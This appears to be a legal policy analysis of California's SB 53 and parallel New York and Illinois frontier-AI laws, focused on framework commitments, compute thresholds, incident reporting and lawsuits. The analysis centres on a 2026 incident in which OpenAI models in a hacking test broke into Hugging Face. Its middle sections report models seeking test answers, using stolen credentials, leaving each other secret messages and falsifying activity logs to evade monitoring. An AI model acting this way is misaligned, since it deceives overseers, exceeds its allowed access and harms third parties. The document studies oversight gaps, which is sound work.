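The note's timing also matters because the disputed safeguard concerns large-scale internal deployment, which could have begun before the public release and before anyone outside OpenAI saw the note. Readers can use a clarification to know what to expect from then on, but it can't show that the company complied before it had explained the wording. The clarification is still useful evidence that OpenAI did not set out to deceive anyone, which is relevant to the false-statement ban and perhaps to the size of a penalty.

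A legislature could settle these points in advance:

> A large frontier developer shall designate one published document as its frontier AI framework and state its commitments in enough detail for an independent reader to determine whether it has complied. If a commitment has more than one reasonable meaning, the more protective meaning applies, unless the developer published a different interpretation before acting. A change takes effect only when the developer publishes it.

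Under this text, OpenAI would probably have violated its framework if it had used the model widely inside the company before publishing the note. It could have relied on the note afterwards, provided the model really lacked autonomy. But a developer could publish a convenient interpretation an hour before each release. The public would at least see it in time to object. A longer notice period would give them more time but make it harder for developers to correct mistakes.

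### A second allegation, and where matters stand

The proposed clause would require one designated document because OpenAI now has two. In May 2026 it published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover its legal duties in California and Europe, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune reports that under the newer document, OpenAI will give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

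In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times in 2026 by leaving those tiers out. According to Forlini, the company had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied, and pointed to its Preparedness Framework evaluations, which have no category for loss of control.

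This case looks stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because a promise to assign a number is a rule. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its framework. If it assigned them privately, it still had to publish summaries of the assessments and their results, and omitting the tiers may breach that duty.

How much OpenAI could owe depends on how a court counts violations. If each model counts as one violation, the maximum is $3 million. If each missing tier counts as one, three models with four categories each make 12 violations, and the maximum is $12 million. OpenAI could argue that this should be $9 million, because one of the four categories, harmful manipulation, is not among the kinds of catastrophic risk that the Act lists.

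California seems to have taken no public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex or the missing tiers as of early December 2026. The Attorney General's office told Fortune in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In late September it subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion, while continuing to monitor the industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November it sued OpenAI, also over cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Without a decided case, developers still have only the statute and one another's behaviour to guide them.

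### A threshold that will go out of date

SB 53's duties apply only to models above the compute threshold, which serves as a proxy for danger. *The governance misspecification problem* calls it "misspecification" when such a proxy stops serving the law's purpose, and gives a US limit on exporting supercomputers as one example.

In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept improving, so the government raised the limit six times, to 85,000 million by the end of 2000. By then, buyers could link cheap unrestricted computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The measure no longer showed which exports were dangerous, but the government kept using it until 2006.

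The Act's threshold for training computation faces similar pressure. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple model to classify images with 93 percent accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5, partly because computing became cheaper and partly because algorithms improved. Cheaper computing makes the threshold too broad, but better algorithms make it too narrow, sometimes quickly. If a dangerous capability takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train in 2025 and that amount halves every year, it would take 10^26 by 2027. The Act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would no longer apply.

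Training compute also misses some sources of progress. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework notes that advances in reasoning "can unlock new capabilities without as much training" as earlier methods. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, and the Act doesn't make clear whether the large model's operations count towards the small one's total.

The $500 million revenue test limits the damage from a threshold that is too broad, because a small company that crosses that threshold has only the lighter duties. It is a better filter than SB 1047's $100 million training-cost test, which would have exempted a powerful model that cost less to train, even if one of the world's richest companies had made it.

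The Legislature knew that the compute threshold would become outdated. From 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria are sensible and close to what Diver meant by accessibility. But the department can only make recommendations, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the threshold. The supercomputer limit went out of date even though the government could raise it without new legislation, so a threshold that only a new statute can change is likely to fall further behind.

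### Covering companies instead of models

Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan have proposed regulating frontier developers as companies. The rules would apply based on a feature of the business, such as its annual spending on AI research and development. They argue that many risks come from how a company behaves as a whole, including how it secures its systems and uses unreleased models, rather than from one model's training run.

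SB 53 regulates partly by company and partly by model. Its revenue test applies to the company, but matters only if the company trains a frontier model, and the company's framework need only cover its frontier models. The table compares SB 53 with a law covering any company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI development. The companies and the $1 billion figure are invented.

| Developer | SB 53 | Spending test |
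|---|---|---|
| Established lab with $10 billion in revenue, whose older models exceeded the threshold and whose newest uses 6 × 10^25 operations | Company covered, newest model not | Covered |
| New lab with no revenue that spends $2 billion a year and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations | Lighter duties, no penalties | Covered |
| Drug company that spends $50 million a year on AI and trains a biology model with 10^24 operations | Not covered | Not covered |
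| Retailer with $50 billion in revenue that spends $200 million a year on AI and trains a chatbot with 10^25 operations | Not covered | Not covered |

The spending test does better on the first two. Revenue is a particularly poor test for a new lab, which may build something dangerous years before it sells anything. SB 53 also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a lab whose sales pass $500 million in January doesn't take on the heavier duties until the following January.

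Both approaches miss the drug company. President Biden's order might have covered it, because the order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A spending test would also miss anyone who steals a powerful model or copies one cheaply, and companies would argue over which expenses count as AI development. Revenue and computing operations are easier to calculate, though outsiders may struggle to verify either at a private company.

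A modest amendment would keep SB 53's numerical thresholds but require a large frontier developer's framework to cover all its general-purpose models. That would bring in the established lab's newest model without adding any companies to the law. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require monitoring and stronger security while developers train and evaluate models. The head of another AI company warned that this would push costs onto smaller rivals (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). California could avoid this by applying the new duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

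### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in a form closer to SB 1047. According to the Institute for Law & AI, that version covered developers that spent at least $100 million on training. It required them to publish a safety protocol and put in place "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. New York amended the Act in 2026 to follow California's model. Illinois enacted its own version, SB 315, that July.

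Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois's law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two. It copies some passages word for word. Like California, Illinois lets a developer publish the required facts about a model "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card". It also encourages, but does not require, disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

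| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules. This power matters more than the larger penalties, because the office could specify how detailed a framework must be or what happens when a framework's wording is unclear. In California, settling those questions would take a lawsuit or a new statute.

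Illinois requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. An audit would also reveal disputes about wording sooner. An auditor checking GPT-5.3-Codex would have had to decide whether the misalignment safeguards applied to the model before reporting whether OpenAI had them. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to accept the developer's reading of its own document.

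### One wording in three states

Because New York and Illinois copied wording from SB 53, a developer can write one framework for all three states, and the two later legislatures avoided most of the drafting work. A court decision in one state would also guide courts in the others. Judges often presume that a legislature which copies another state's law also adopts the interpretation that state's courts had already given it. That presumption can't help much here, because California's courts had apparently not interpreted SB 53 before the other two states copied it.

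Legislators copied the Act before any court had tested it, which also spread its weaknesses to the other two laws. If better algorithms allow developers to train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, those models will fall outside all three laws at about the same time. The definition of a critical safety incident, which the Hugging Face intrusion tested within months, raises a similar concern. If one of the laws had used a different trigger, such as a company's spending, it could have covered models that the others missed, although developers would then have had to track two tests.

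Identical statutes can still produce different results, because much of the binding text is in the companies' frameworks. From 2027, three attorneys general could interpret the same sentence in an OpenAI document differently. Breaking a commitment once could bring a fine of up to $1 million in each state, and breaking it again could bring fines of $7 million across the three. A careful developer would follow the strictest interpretation everywhere, which may give New York's rule-writing office influence well beyond the state.

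## The Hugging Face intrusion and the definition of a reportable incident

SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Their usual safeguards had been switched off. No injuries have been reported.

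The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm and are easy to rule out here. The other covers models that deceive their developers. It doesn't require harm, but it has several conditions, and lawyers could argue about all of them.

### The three kinds that require harm

The California Legislature defines critical safety incidents to include accessing, altering or copying out a frontier model's weights without authorization, if doing so results in death or bodily injury. Public accounts describe OpenAI's models as searching for test answers, not weights, and nobody was injured, so this part of the definition does not apply.

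The Act also covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The intrusion resembles two of the dangers in the definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the definition requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A risk more naturally "materializes" when the feared outcome happens, as a flood risk does when the water arrives rather than when it starts to rain. On that reading, Hugging Face's losses were far too small to qualify. Someone could argue instead that the risk materializes as soon as the model does the dangerous thing, so that any resulting harm counts.

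Finally, the definition includes loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury", so one injured person would be enough. The Act does not define loss of control, and OpenAI's John Lindsay declined to classify the event at a legislative hearing on August 10. He said that OpenAI considers whether a model was working towards the objective it was given and whether humans could contain it, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The models were still trying to pass their test, but they moved through outside systems for days. Without an injury, the event does not meet this part of the definition, whichever fact matters more.

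### The deception clause

The remaining kind of incident involves a frontier model that meets five conditions:

- it "uses deceptive techniques";
- it uses them "against the frontier developer";
- it does so "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer;
- this happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior";
- it happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

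The clause applies to unreleased models as well as public ones. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, give the best analysis so far in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They concluded that the event might meet some of the conditions, but it was far from clear that it met them all. They wrote in July, before some important evidence came out.

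On deception, they pointed out that the models might have used every available means to solve the task, and that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they did. Breaking through a barrier is not in itself deceptive. But in late August the evaluator METR reported that the models' agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. The Legislature wrote about deceptive "techniques", and a false log entry misleads whoever reads it, regardless of what the model intended. A lawyer for OpenAI could therefore make only a weak argument that deception requires an intention to mislead, which a model may not have.

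The deception also has to be aimed at the developer. The models' use of stolen credentials did the most damage, but it doesn't count toward this condition because it deceived Hugging Face, not OpenAI. The false logs are better evidence, because OpenAI relied on them to see what its models were doing. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the models may also have been trying to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information, which would have deceived OpenAI as the examiner.

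OpenAI could argue that the models deceived it to get the test answers, not "to subvert" anything, but this confuses the final goal with the steps towards it. A thief who covers a security camera wants the jewels, but covers the camera to defeat the monitoring. OpenAI's better argument is that the escape and the deception may have been separate. If the models got out through a software flaw and falsified only records unrelated to the escape, they subverted the controls without deception. But falsifying those records would still have subverted the monitoring, and the clause requires subverting only the controls or the monitoring, not both.

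### What is "this behavior"?

The models were taking a test designed to make them hack. If "this behavior" means hacking, the law's exclusion for evaluations applies and OpenAI had nothing to report. If it means deceiving the developer, the exclusion does not apply, because OpenAI had not designed the test to find out whether its models would falsify logs or escape. KQED took the first view in July, reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

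The argument for that view is that a hacking test invites a model to get past security controls, and skilled hackers hide their activity, so the models did what the test asked but chose the wrong target. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that would normally have stopped such behaviour. The exclusion also covers the "context" of an evaluation, which might include anything that results from the evaluation.

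The case against reading "this behavior" as hacking is stronger. "This" has to refer to something already mentioned, as "so" did in *Van Buren*, and the only behaviour the clause mentions is using deception to subvert the developer's controls. The hacking interpretation would also defeat the purpose of the exclusion. Suppose a developer builds a test to see whether a model will lie to its supervisors, and the model lies. The Legislature must have had such tests in mind, since otherwise developers would have to report successful safety research. But the test does not elicit hacking, so under the hacking interpretation the exclusion would not cover it.

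A locksmiths' exam is designed to elicit lock-picking, but not to have a candidate pick the lock on the examiner's desk, take the answer sheet and alter the sign-in book. Arnold and Llerena reach a similar conclusion about OpenAI's test, though they say only that the condition is "arguably met".

### Did the event show increased catastrophic risk?

Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy. The intrusion caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far less than mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. They also note that most improvements in a model's abilities make it more dangerous in some way, so an incident that only reveals greater ability may not be enough.

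On the other side, the models did two of the things that the Legislature lists as routes to catastrophe, and the target was a real company. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, described the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models autonomously breaking into the live systems of uninvolved companies. The first event of its kind almost certainly changes a reasonable estimate of the risk.

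The text does not settle the argument because it gives no baseline for the increase in risk. The baseline could be the risk before the incident, the risk the developer had believed there was, or the risk with an older model. The wording also repeats the same qualification, since a catastrophic risk is already a "material" risk that a model will "materially contribute" to a disaster, and the incident must then show that this risk has "materially increased".

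Requiring all five conditions makes the clause narrower than any one of them suggests. If a developer's lawyers think each condition has an 80 percent chance of being met, and the conditions are independent, the chance that all five are met is only 33 percent. The conditions overlap, so the true figure would be higher. A developer could conclude in good faith that it probably did not have to report, even though each condition, taken separately, was probably met.

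The company must also make this judgement before it reports, often before it knows what happened. Arnold and Llerena object that the clause requires a developer to already have the information that an incident report is supposed to produce.

### What officials told the public

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether anyone had used the state's reporting portal. Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that the OpenAI event "did not meet the threshold". He did not explain why. The deception clause contains no number, so the word "threshold" fits it less naturally than it fits 50 casualties or a billion dollars.

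Snow may have been relying on an incomplete description of the law. He cited Bauer-Kahan's earlier remark that a loss of control counts only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. That misstates the law, because a loss of control that injures one person is reportable. The hearing's background paper, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described the duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. KQED had described it in much the same way. Both omitted the deception clause, the only part of the definition that OpenAI's event could meet.

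None of these speakers and writers had an obvious reason to distort the law. The three harm-based kinds of incident are easy to summarise together, but the deception clause comes last in the list and is hard to summarise. Snow's conclusion may still be right, but the public has not heard the state's reasoning on the one open question.

Bauer-Kahan criticised the law for leaving "gaping holes" in what the state can find out. In September a spokesperson for the emergency office defended the law to Mission Local, saying that the Legislature had not meant companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is true, and the state does not need reports of minor incidents such as a stolen laptop. But the critics were asking about an intrusion that the office's deputy director had called one of the first of its kind.

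A better defence of the narrow reporting duty is that it keeps the number of reports manageable and does not discourage companies from running difficult tests. Bauer-Kahan also conceded that the companies' voluntary disclosures had probably helped the state more than a report under SB 53 would have. SB 53 requires a report to contain little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. Arnold and Llerena note that it could omit details such as how hard the test environment was to escape and how long the company took to notice.

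Voluntary disclosure has limits too. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the breach secret. OpenAI also set the terms of METR's investigation, which covered 18 days and did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

### How the harm requirement got into the bill

The Legislature narrowed the definition about a week before it passed the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated September 11, lists the changes made to address opponents' concerns. One limited certain kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm".

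The San Francisco Public Press traced part of this change through the bill's amendments. In July 2025 the bill required companies to report the theft or unauthorized alteration of model weights if it could lead to safety risks. An amendment on September 5 added the requirement of death or injury. Under this part of the definition, a developer that discovers a foreign spy copying its best model now has nothing to report until somebody gets hurt. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the newspaper that whoever fully controls a stolen model can train away its safeguards. Senator Wiener's spokesperson attributed the late amendments to talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocates and academics, but his office said it could not answer questions about who had been involved in individual edits.

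The Act's whistleblower provisions define "critical safety incident" more broadly. Under that definition, a theft of weights counts if it damages property, even if nobody is injured. If criminals used a stolen model to empty bank accounts, the theft would be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower protections, but not under the requirement to report incidents to the state.

A press release on Wiener's California State Senate website gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report. The release may describe an earlier draft of the bill, but anyone who relied on it would have expected OpenAI to report the July intrusion.

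### A gap and a contested reading

The Legislature wrote in its findings that incident reporting should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and it named AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among its concerns. An unsupervised intrusion into another company is plainly within that purpose, but the three harm-based parts of the definition do not cover it. The Legislature created this gap deliberately, and a court could not close it by interpretation, even under the liberal reading the Act requires, because "causing death or bodily injury" has only one plausible meaning.

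The reading of the deception clause is contested. Given METR's evidence about the logs, the event probably meets the first four conditions, but either side could reasonably win on the last. It would therefore be unfair to say that OpenAI clearly broke the law or that it was clearly allowed to stay silent.

The clause leaves a gap however one reads it, as Anthropic's incidents show. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its test logs. Its representative Kyla Guru told the August hearing that the company had found three cases in which Claude models entered real organizations' systems. A test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, and the models had been told they were offline. No model escaped and, on Guru's account, nothing looks like deception of Anthropic, so the clause does not apply. One of the models was also not a frontier model, so the reporting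 duty does not cover it.

The gap matters most for early warnings, because a reporting duty that begins only when someone is injured comes too late to alert the state to them. Mission Local reports that OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, and Snow told legislators that the company had seen similar misbehaviour in the weeks before the intrusion.

### New York's clause, before and after

New York's original RAISE Act covered events such as a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of a model, and the loss of human control, according to the San Francisco Public Press. It did not require injury or deception, but the event had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The July intrusion easily fits the listed events, so there would have been one main dispute, over the meaning of that phrase, instead of five.

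New York's final version adopts California's definition but changes the deadline. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning facts that establish a "reasonable belief" that one has, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Gluck also says the final law requires "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, but that phrase seems to be left over from the original bill, since California's definition does not contain it and Gluck describes the two definitions as identical.

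The "reasonable belief" test prevents a developer from delaying a report by prolonging its investigation. Suppose a company finds suspicious logs on day 0, has good reason to believe on day 4 that a reportable incident occurred, and confirms it on day 30. In New York the report is due on day 7. In California the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only on day 30, which would make the report due on day 45.

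But the test does not widen the definition of a critical safety incident. The company must still reasonably believe that one has occurred, and a lawyer who doubts that the event showed increased catastrophic risk could raise the same doubt under New York's law. That law was not yet in force in July 2026. Under its final text, OpenAI would have faced the same uncertainty with less time to resolve it, but the original text would probably have required a report.

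### Proposed amendments

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked for rules on models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise" that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

This is much clearer than the deception clause. It covers the July intrusion regardless of what the models meant to do, and the word "could" brings in some near misses. But the word "and" means that the conduct must threaten confidential information as well as security controls. A model that broke into a hospital's network and shut down its equipment without being able to read any files would not qualify. A model that deceived its developer without threatening anyone else would not qualify either. The Next Web also describes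 the duty as one to monitor for such conduct, which a company could do without telling the state what it found.

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on AI safety. On October 27, at a hearing on how SB 53 was working, Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills once the Legislature returned (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). As of November, none of this had produced a new definition of a reportable incident, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still needs to secure.

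Arnold and Llerena propose that either deception or loss of control should be enough to require a report, but that neither should be necessary. They would also let an agency refine the list, and let a company send a short notice first and the details once it has dealt with the emergency.

### Redrafting the clause

A replacement for the deception clause could describe what the model did and leave out what the event shows about catastrophe:

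> A critical safety incident also includes an event in which a frontier model:
>
> (A) enters another organization's computer system without permission, when no person directed it to enter that system, and obtains nonpublic information, changes data or disrupts the system; or
>
> (B) falsifies records, hides its actions or bypasses a control, so that its developer cannot detect or stop those actions for more than one hour.
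>
> Paragraph (B) does not apply if the developer's written test plan invited the model to attempt that act and the effects stayed inside the test environment.

The table applies the enacted clause, OpenAI's proposal and this draft to five events. The last three are invented.

| Event | Enacted deception clause | OpenAI's proposal | Redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The July intrusion into Hugging Face | Arguable | Covered | Covered by (A) |
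| Claude models enter real organizations through a misconfigured test | Not covered | Probably covered | Probably covered by (A) |
| A model falsifies its logs for two days but never leaves its developer's network | Arguable | Not covered | Covered by (B) |
| Routine sandbox test: a model switches off a monitor in a test built to see whether it will | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Trivial breach: a model opens a forbidden but public web page, and the developer stops it within ten minutes | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

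The redraft would have required OpenAI to report the July intrusion even if OpenAI's models had been entirely open about what they were doing. Its exclusion for tests refers to a document written in advance, so nobody would have to work out what "this behavior" means.

The one-hour limit is arbitrary, and a model can do a lot of damage in 50 minutes. Developers would also be tempted to write test plans that invite every kind of misbehaviour, although the exclusion would not help them once the effects spread beyond the test. Lawyers could still argue about whether someone "directed" a model to enter a system. In Anthropic's cases, for example, the real organizations had names very similar to those of the fictional targets in the models' instructions.

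Nobody knows how many reports the draft would produce. Three cases in 141,000 logs suggest that paragraph (A) would not overwhelm the state with reports, but that figure comes from one company's review of its own cybersecurity tests. Paragraph (B) could produce many more, since a coding assistant may bypass a minor control to finish a job. The Legislature could require prompt reports under (A) and let large developers list events under (B) in the summaries they already send to the emergency office every three months.

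## Suits under general laws where the AI statutes did not reach

SB 53 gave California no clear way to penalise OpenAI for the Hugging Face intrusion. It was debatable whether the company had to report it, and the Act contains no general duty to test models safely. On November 16, 2026, the Attorney General sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which applies to almost every business in the state, and the law of public nuisance, which has been in California's Civil Code since 1872. Neither law mentions AI. Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued five AI developers under the UCL.

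### Two very general laws

The UCL prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". Each of the three adjectives is a separate ground for suing:

- A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. A restaurant that violates a hygiene code therefore violates the UCL too.
- A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The state doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.
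- A practice is unfair if a court finds it so, and California's courts have not agreed on how to decide.

Some judges weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. Others ask whether it goes against a policy found in a specific law. Still others borrow a federal test and ask whether consumers suffered a substantial injury that they could not reasonably have avoided and that no benefit outweighed.

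An AI developer that switches off a model's safeguards for a hacking test can't know in advance which legal test a judge will use, and the choice could matter. If the judge weighs harm against usefulness, the developer can argue that hacking tests reveal dangerous abilities before criminals find them. If the judge looks for a policy in a specific law, the state can point to the concerns about loss of control in SB 53's findings. Under the federal test, the developer would stress that the victims lost little.

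California's Civil Code defines a public nuisance as something that harms health or obstructs the free use of property and affects a whole community or a "considerable number of persons". Courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. Like "publisher" in Section 230, "nuisance" has a much wider meaning in law than in everyday use. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for home use decades earlier, when selling it was legal. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, because it thought nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product.

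### Why SB 53 doesn't block these suits

OpenAI could argue that the Legislature considered frontier AI in 2025, chose a few specific duties, and left everything else lawful. The main obstacle to this argument is *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), which concerned a mobile phone company that had sold handsets below cost. The California Supreme Court held that the practice might be unfair under the UCL even if it did not violate the state's specific law on below-cost sales. A court may not use the UCL to punish conduct that the Legislature has clearly permitted, but conduct is not permitted merely because the Legislature failed to prohibit it. Nuisance law has a similar exception for anything done under "the express authority of a statute", and no provision of SB 53 expressly authorises a company to test dangerous models without adequate containment.

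SB 53 also addresses the question directly, with a savings clause that adds the Act's duties to those under other laws and preserves existing rights and remedies. However, the Act bars cities and counties from enforcing rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Because of the savings clause, a violation of SB 53 can lead to remedies under other laws that SB 53 itself doesn't provide. A start-up that lies about catastrophic risk from its frontier model owes no penalty under SB 53. But the lie is still unlawful, so the Attorney General could seek a penalty for it under the UCL. A private party who lost money because of the lie could arguably ask a court for an injunction, even though only the Attorney General can collect SB 53's own penalties. California's consumer privacy law prevents such private suits by stating that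 it can't serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. SB 53 doesn't go that far.

### California's case against OpenAI

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the intrusion as the foreseeable result of OpenAI testing models in a flawed environment when it knew they were dangerous. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The company later admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

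The suit does not appear to allege any breach of SB 53. The complaint's caption cites only the UCL and the nuisance statute. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, breaks the claims down as follows, and SB 53 is not among them:

- OpenAI created a public nuisance, because its models obstructed the use of other people's property and its practices endanger anyone with an internet-connected device.
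- It committed fraudulent acts, both by misleading the public about safety and through its agents' use of impersonation and stolen credentials.
- It acted unfairly by developing highly capable models without safeguards that matched the risk.

The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If one of those policies was the company's frontier AI framework, the failure would violate SB 53 and could carry a penalty of up to $1 million. But in the complaint, the Attorney General uses the allegation to support the claim that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. This may be easier than enforcing the framework under SB 53. The state would first have to establish what the framework requires, which is difficult when the wording is as disputed as it was for GPT-5.3-Codex. Under the "fraudulent" branch of the UCL, the court asks what the public would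 have understood, so the company's private interpretation doesn't help it.

Unlike the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the UCL does not require the state to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the intrusion. The state's claim about stolen credentials is probably its weakest, because the UCL's "fraudulent" branch protects members of the public from deception, and using a stolen password to log in to a server does not deceive a member of the public.

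The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business arm. If each of 80 incidents counts once against both, the total is 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. Penalties on the deception claims could be far higher if the court counts every time someone received a misleading statement. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each violation. The Attorney General is also seeking restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and orders to stop the unlawful practices and fix the nuisance.

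OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has found. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also reports his statement that the company has published technical reports and strengthened safeguards since July, among other steps. Pusateri said OpenAI had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office, but the complaint alleges that it answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

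The complaint about being singled out is not a legal defence, but it could affect the argument about fairness, because a judge may hesitate to call one company's failure unfair if no developer can reliably contain its models. The state's best answer is the allegation about missed warnings. Noticing that agents are using other people's computers is ordinary monitoring, and a company could fail at it even if containment were easy.

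### The nonprofits' case against five developers

The nonprofits want much more. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed jointly with Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants. It says that "Defendants must be stopped" and relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. For example, it cites a stock market filing in which Anthropic said insurers might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

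The plaintiffs must first show that they may sue. The Attorney General can bring a UCL case without having lost anything, but since 2004 a private plaintiff must have "lost money or property" because of the practice, so fear of a future catastrophe is not enough. The most helpful precedent for the nonprofits is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The California Supreme Court held that such spending can count as a loss if the practice threatened the organisation's existing mission and the spending was not on the lawsuit itself. Public Citizen, which campaigns on many subjects, could argue that the companies forced it to move staff from other work. A group founded to campaign about AI may find it harder to separate such costs from its normal budget.

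The second problem is deciding what a judge could order. An injunction has to be clear enough for a company to know what it must stop doing, so the court would face the same drafting choices that legislators faced.

| Possible order | Could a company tell how to comply? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Do not develop unsafe AI | No | It repeats the standard without adding anything |
| Do not train a model more capable than your best released one | Only with an agreed measure of capability | Nobody has a single accepted measure |
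| Do not train any model with more than 10^26 operations | Yes | It turns the threshold for SB 53's duties into a ban the Legislature never passed |
| Do not run hacking tests on systems with a route to the internet | Mostly | It would leave most frontier development untouched |

The third order comes closest to what the nonprofits want, but a court is unlikely to issue it. California judges can decline a UCL case if deciding it would require them to settle complex economic policy or do a regulator's job, and deciding whether to halt an industry clearly would. The fourth order is more realistic, and the recent incidents would support it. But an order about hacking tests might not have prevented another incident cited in the complaint, in which an AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

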